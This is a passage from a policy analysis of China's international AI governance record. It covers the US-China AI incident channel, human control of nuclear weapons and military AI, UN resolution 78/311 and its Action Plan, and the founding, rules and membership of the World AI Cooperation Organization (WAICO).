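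BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed at the summit to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but did not say what they were. The phrase does not appear in the Chinese account or in the Reuters report on Bessent's remarks after the summit, so there is little reason to treat it as the name of an actual agreement.

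It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. Bessent had described the summit itself as the occasion for advancing the dialogue, and officials may have met alongside it. But neither the Chinese account nor the Reuters report mentions a session, which is a little surprising for a meeting that both governments had announced.

### Who is in charge of the channel

Neither government has publicly named a head for the incident channel, but its creators were not the ones who met in Geneva. Berkowitz reported that Bessent worked on it in the talks before the September summit. China's commerce ministry announced the first exchange, and Global Times describes Vice Premier He Lifeng as China's lead person for economic and trade affairs with the United States. In 2024, Wang and Sullivan set up the Geneva dialogue, and Wang's ministry chaired it.

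Wang still has influence, since his Party office coordinates the commerce ministry's work with that of other departments. He is still the official who tells Chinese and foreign audiences what the presidents agreed. But he no longer appears to be the negotiator on AI, and his remarks since September are weaker evidence of China's bargaining position than the readouts of his talks with Sullivan were.

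Putting AI in the trade talks has advantages, because the talks are frequent (September's was the eighth round) and the negotiators have the presidents' attention. The danger is that safety becomes something to bargain with. Bessent's comments in one interview after Shenzhen show how closely the subjects are now linked. He praised an agreement on AI with China, defended the limits on chip sales, and called an American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If a tariff truce collapses, a warning system that belongs to the same negotiation could collapse with it. A channel run by technical staff with a separate mandate would be less exposed to that risk, though its staff might find it harder to reach a minister in an emergency.

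### Nuclear weapons

The firmest military commitment dates from the end of Biden's presidency. In May 2024, Harjani notes, a State Department official urged China to match a 2022 American pledge to preserve human control over nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner, the wording of the Global AI Governance Initiative. Both governments reported the point about nuclear weapons, which is not true of much of the 2026 record.

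The commitment covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It does not cover the software that detects an apparent attack or recommends a response, though a leader with a few minutes to decide might rely heavily on such software. Neither side can check whether the other complies. China also gave up little by making the commitment, because it has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a country that plans only to retaliate has less need for a fast, automated launch.

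American critics point to a different problem, the growth of China's arsenal. Harjani cites an estimate of about 500 warheads in January 2024, up from 410 a year earlier and 350 in 2021. China usually replies in arms-control debates that the country with the larger arsenal should move first, and the same estimate put the United States at 3,708. Neither argument counts against the statement on human control, which doesn't depend on the number of warheads either country has. But the disagreement may be why the two governments have not built on the statement.

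### Other military uses of AI

At the UN in May 2026, Wang called for UN-backed safeguards on military AI. This fits his preference for UN-centred governance. That preference also gives China a reason to be wary of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which a few governments started outside the UN.

China's conduct at those summits fits this explanation only in part. It supported the call to action at the first, in The Hague in 2023, but declined to endorse the blueprint that about sixty countries, including the United States, backed in Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not. If China objected only to the venue, it should have withheld its support in 2023 as well. The later texts were more detailed, which may have mattered more than the venue.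 Washington's refusal in 2026 also made it easier for Beijing to refuse, since a military power seldom wants to accept limits that its main rival has just rejected.

A vote inside the UN is a better test of Wang's argument. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and it banned nothing. It passed with 152 votes in favour, but China abstained, so Beijing did not support a mild text on military AI even in the forum it recommends to other countries.

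China says it wants a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the UN weapons talks, it listed five features of such systems: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention from start to finish, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that take them beyond what people expect. Critics reply that hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would leave China free to build nearly everything it might use. China argues that states must agree on what they are banning before they ban it. This is reasonable up to a point, and a loose definition could cover missile defences that have to fire faster than a person can react. But China's definition would exclude any weapon that its operators could switch off, no matter how little they knew about what it was about to hit.

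The June 2026 white paper's call for constant human control of weapons goes much further than this, but it is a proposal to other states, not a rule for the Chinese armed forces.

On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The Chinese account includes general remarks by Xi on keeping AI under human control but records no agreement about armed forces. The principle of human control is well supported because both sides report it, but only the American side has reported the military agreement.

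Bessent also described the agreement in two ways that differ in scope. In one version, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would include a drone's choice of a single target. In the other, no "major military operation" starts without a human being involved. That might cover only the order to begin a campaign, after which drones could choose targets without human involvement. Involvement is a weak requirement in either version, since an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute is involved in all of those decisions.

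China has not publicized the agreement, which is odd because even Bessent's stronger version goes no further than what the white paper had already proposed. Perhaps the presidents only discussed the matter, and Bessent presented the discussion as an achievement. Beijing may also prefer a principle for all states over a bilateral promise that Washington could later accuse it of breaking.

A separate military arrangement might eventually make such promises more useful. In September the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum "as soon as possible" on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). China's list of outcomes presents the memorandum separately from the AI channel, with no link between them. It is unclear which channel the two sides would use if a military AI system caused an incident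 at sea.

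## What China has done on capacity-building and new institutions

In March 2024 Wang promised that China would bring a resolution on AI capacity-building to the UN General Assembly. China kept that promise, and the Assembly adopted the resolution in July. China's later promises to developing countries are harder to check, and its largest step, the founding of WAICO, does not fully fit with another request Wang made in 2024.

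### The UN resolution

Resolution 78/311, which is not binding and covers only civilian AI, calls on states to help developing countries build their AI capacity. It also calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, and Chinese diplomats can quote that language against American export controls.

Wang told the UN that the resolution's 143 co-sponsors showed the "ardent hope" of countries, especially in the Global South, to take part in developing and governing AI. The number of co-sponsors shows broad support for the aim, but co-sponsoring required very little of them, and most stood to receive help.

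The American-led resolution of March 2024, which more than 120 countries backed, dealt with AI more broadly. It called for safe, secure and trustworthy systems, linked them to human rights, and asked for support for developing countries. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, described the American text as "more general" and China's as "complementary" to it, according to Geopolitechs. This seems fair, since China wrote a separate resolution on one theme of the March text and did not reopen the argument about rights.

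### The Action Plan and its ten workshops

On 25 September 2024, Wang announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan at a high-level meeting to carry out the resolution. More than 80 countries and international organisations sent senior representatives, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation* (2024).

China's plan has five aims: to connect countries' AI and digital infrastructure, apply AI in industries such as farming and manufacturing, train people, make data more secure and diverse, and keep AI safe and controllable. It lists ten actions, including joint laboratories, cooperation on AI models for health care and poverty reduction, language data for under-served languages, and exchanges on how to test and certify AI systems.

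Nine of the ten actions begin with what China or its government "is ready to" do. The plan names no partner country and no sum of money. Some actions are also narrower than the aims they correspond to. Under safety, for example, China proposes joint risk assessments of AI research and a UN framework of standards, but the matching action offers policy exchanges, shared testing practices and a general promise to address risks together. The plan also suggests exploring a global data-sharing platform, but none of the actions includes one.

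Wang's promise of ten AI workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025 is specific enough to check. The workshop that China and the UN held in Shanghai from 3 to 6 September 2024, three weeks before his announcement, does not count towards the ten, because the plan was for ten new events that would build on it. The Shanghai government's *China and UN collaborate on AI capacity building at Shanghai workshop* (2024) describes that earlier workshop, in which nearly 40 countries took part.

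The plan also does not define "workshop", so a four-day meeting for officials from forty countries and an afternoon of online lectures would each count as one. Translations of the speech differ on how firm the promise is. In the ministry's English version, China "will hold" the ten events, while in the translation by Geopolitechs it "plan[s] to host" them.

It is hard to establish how many of the ten courses took place, who attended and what they studied. In June 2026, almost six months after the deadline, Zhou Haibing of China's economic planning agency said that China had carried out regular exchanges and training programmes for developing countries. Zhao does not report him giving a figure. China probably met the target, since ten short courses in fifteen months would be a small undertaking for a government of its size, but this is a guess based on its capacity, so the promise is best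 treated as unconfirmed.

China has since made a larger promise of the same kind, planning some 5,000 training opportunities through cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Counting people is better than counting events, but "opportunities" is also an imprecise unit.

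Wang also proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal caucus of states that support a cause. This one is separate from the Group of Friends of Global Governance, which he addressed in May 2026. The capacity-building group's practical results, like the number of workshops, are hard to establish. Such groups have no powers and usually no budget, so one could expect little more than meetings and joint statements.

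The UN had its own plans for the same problem. In *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation*, delivered at the September 2024 meeting, Amina Mohammed listed an advisory body's proposals for a network of AI centres to share expertise and training data, and for a global fund on AI for development. China chose to propose a programme under its own name rather than put its money and teachers into these, and ten months later it proposed an organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

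### What WAICO is

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era*. In June 2026 Wang said China was speeding up preparations for it. On 16 July he signed the founding agreement for the Chinese government, alongside representatives of the other founding members. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

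Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to CCTV News. By November China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 38 founding members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European office that tracks Chinese standards, lists the first 37. Sixteen are in Asia (where SESEC places Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria, Egypt or any member of the European Union.

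Thirty-eight is about a quarter of the number of states that co-sponsored China's resolution. The comparison is slightly unfair, because joining an organisation takes longer than co-sponsoring a text and brings annual dues. But it suggests that, so far, many more states support capacity-building in general than want a Chinese-led body to deliver it.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include capacity-building, scientific cooperation, support for open-source AI, and a platform for matching supply with demand, presumably by pairing members that need a system with suppliers that have one. It is also meant to align members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to promote convergence with the UN's work.

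WAICO's Council, made up of all members, takes decisions, and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council decides by consensus or, if every effort to reach consensus fails, by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. Magliveras describes no veto for China, so WAICO's formal rules are more equal than the Security Council's. But China will still have influence beyond its vote because it hosts the organization and is the most advanced AI power among the members.

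WAICO's money comes partly from members' annual contributions. The scale is based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts its members into contribution classes, with a special class for the least developed. WAICO may also earn revenue from projects and accept donations from governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore, with the Council's approval, help fund the platform that introduces it to customers.

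None of this creates a regulator. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, had responded to China's 2025 proposal by arguing for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. Magliveras's account of the agreement mentions no power to monitor or inspect. This may be part of what attracts countries to join. CCTV News, citing unnamed sources, reported that membership would not put "unnecessary constraints" on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others.

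The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature voted for it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said China was the first to ratify. Ratification is a firmer commitment than anything else China has done on AI governance abroad, because it turns a proposal into a treaty obligation.

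Magliveras worries about the low threshold. With only three members, WAICO could begin work quickly, but it would hardly be a world organisation, and its future would be in doubt if other signatories were slow to ratify. The first few members would also make the early decisions, such as those on rules of procedure, before most signatories had a vote. China ratified first, so it will take part in those decisions.

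### Inside or outside the UN

The day after the signing, Wang met UN Secretary-General António Guterres in Shanghai and gave him three reasons for creating WAICO. According to the Chinese-language readout from China's foreign ministry, the organisation is meant to help AI develop in a way that benefits all humanity, help the Global South keep up and avoid a new AI divide, and help the UN play its role as the main channel in AI. Xinhua's English report gives the first two reasons but omits the one about the UN, along with Wang's remark that the UN must only grow stronger, never weaker.

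A foreign reader of the English report could conclude that Wang told the UN's chief about the plan without giving the UN a role in it. An editor probably cut the reference to the UN's role, because Chinese officials make the same point in English elsewhere. On 31 July, Fu told a briefing in New York that WAICO would "complement and reinforce" the UN's work, and called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, according to China Daily (2026).

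In September 2024, Wang called for a mechanism within the UN framework, but WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication. Any state may apply to join, but the Council decides on applications, and most countries have not signed.

China's best defence is that the two bodies do different jobs, with the UN making the rules and WAICO training people and finding them technology. Regional development banks and many aid agencies also work outside the UN without anyone thinking they undermine it. The priorities CCTV News reported for WAICO support this reading, since capacity-building comes first and matching supply with demand second.

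The defence is weaker for the agreement's provisions on governance rules and technical standards, which should fall to the UN if the UN is the main channel. At least one group of members seems to value these provisions most. The RCC, which coordinates communications policy among post-Soviet states, listed harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions in its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Six RCC members were among the original signatories.

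Magliveras thinks WAICO could matter because the UN has produced so little. The UN's resolutions and Global Dialogue cannot create binding law on AI, and nobody there is negotiating a treaty. If WAICO adopted principles that bound its members, he argues, the UN could hardly leave WAICO out of later discussions. This would be compatible with Wang's promise to help the UN, but it would also let a group that China had assembled write the first draft of international AI rules. This is still speculation, because WAICO has adopted no rules.

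Both accounts of the meeting include Guterres's offer of UN support. In the Chinese readout, he "completely" agrees with the main proposals in Xi's conference speech. In Xinhua's English version, he says only that the speech's emphasis on AI for good, inclusiveness and security was highly consistent with the UN's goals. Both accounts are Chinese, and Guterres was unlikely to criticise a signing he had come to watch. His technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, was more guarded at the New York briefing. He called the Shanghai conference a "significant step forward" on capacity-building but said that "the UN should remain the inclusive home for AI governance". The UN seems to welcome WAICO as a source of help but not as a competitor.

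### Whose interests it serves

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, regards WAICO as one of several parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from a Slovak think tank, he argues that China does not need WAICO to replace the UN, because an organisation that trains officials, sets technical standards and builds networks gradually shapes which practices governments regard as normal. Its members can then promote those practices in more influential bodies. Caster is concerned that they will promote state control of information without the limits of human rights law.

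His mechanism is plausible, and it would work even if every course were useful to those who took it. But it is a forecast, and a week of lectures in Shanghai may not have much effect on members such as Brazil and South Africa, which have their own legal traditions.

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, doubts that WAICO's importance lies in rule-making. It seems to her mostly to group together things China already does with individual countries, and to be vague in the same way as other recent Chinese initiatives. She expects it to give China a wider range of partners, a steady group of supporters for its positions at the UN, and new channels for Chinese AI. Standards would then spread with the models and infrastructure that countries adopt, even without a signed agreement.

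The Action Plan gives some support to the charge that capacity-building serves Chinese exports. One action is deeper international cooperation on the "AI industry and supply chain", and another offers exchanges with Chinese industrial alliances. Chatham House argues that China's bid to lead on governance would lack traction without models like Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released just before the conference. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and adapt. It ranked near the top of one index of leading systems and cost much less to run than its American rivals.

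The help serves China's interests, but it can also benefit those who receive it. A ministry that can run a good model cheaply on its own computers gets a useful tool and depends less on the supplier than if it rented access by the month. The profits are doubtful, so China may gain more influence than income. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, points out in the CEIAS collection that companies cannot charge much for a model that anyone may download.

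Chatham House cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Such restrictions would be hard to reconcile with Wang's 2024 appeal not to "erect walls", and they would hurt the countries WAICO is supposed to help.

Blablová also cites studies in which the safety rules of some leading Chinese models were easier to bypass through prompting than those of comparable Western models. Distributing such models through WAICO would spread this weakness unless the organisation also encouraged better testing. She thinks it could do so, and the agreement's purposes include safe and trustworthy AI, but the announced projects mainly concern training and access.

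Recipient governments have been positive, at least in public. At the New York briefing, Pakistan's UN ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, called WAICO timely. He said developing countries need data, computing capacity, models and technical support, not only finished AI products, so that they can develop and adapt AI themselves. Moses Jeres, of Zambia's mission to the UN, said that computing power, rather than ambition or talent, is the "binding constraint" for most African countries. He welcomed the computing commitments China had made in Shanghai.

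Both men were speaking at an event that China's mission had organised, so their praise is weak evidence. Their requests are more informative because they differ from China's most precise promises, which give numbers for workshops and training places. Jeres put the need for computing first, but on this the Action Plan expresses only a readiness to "jointly develop AI infrastructure", and China itself has limited access to the most advanced chips.
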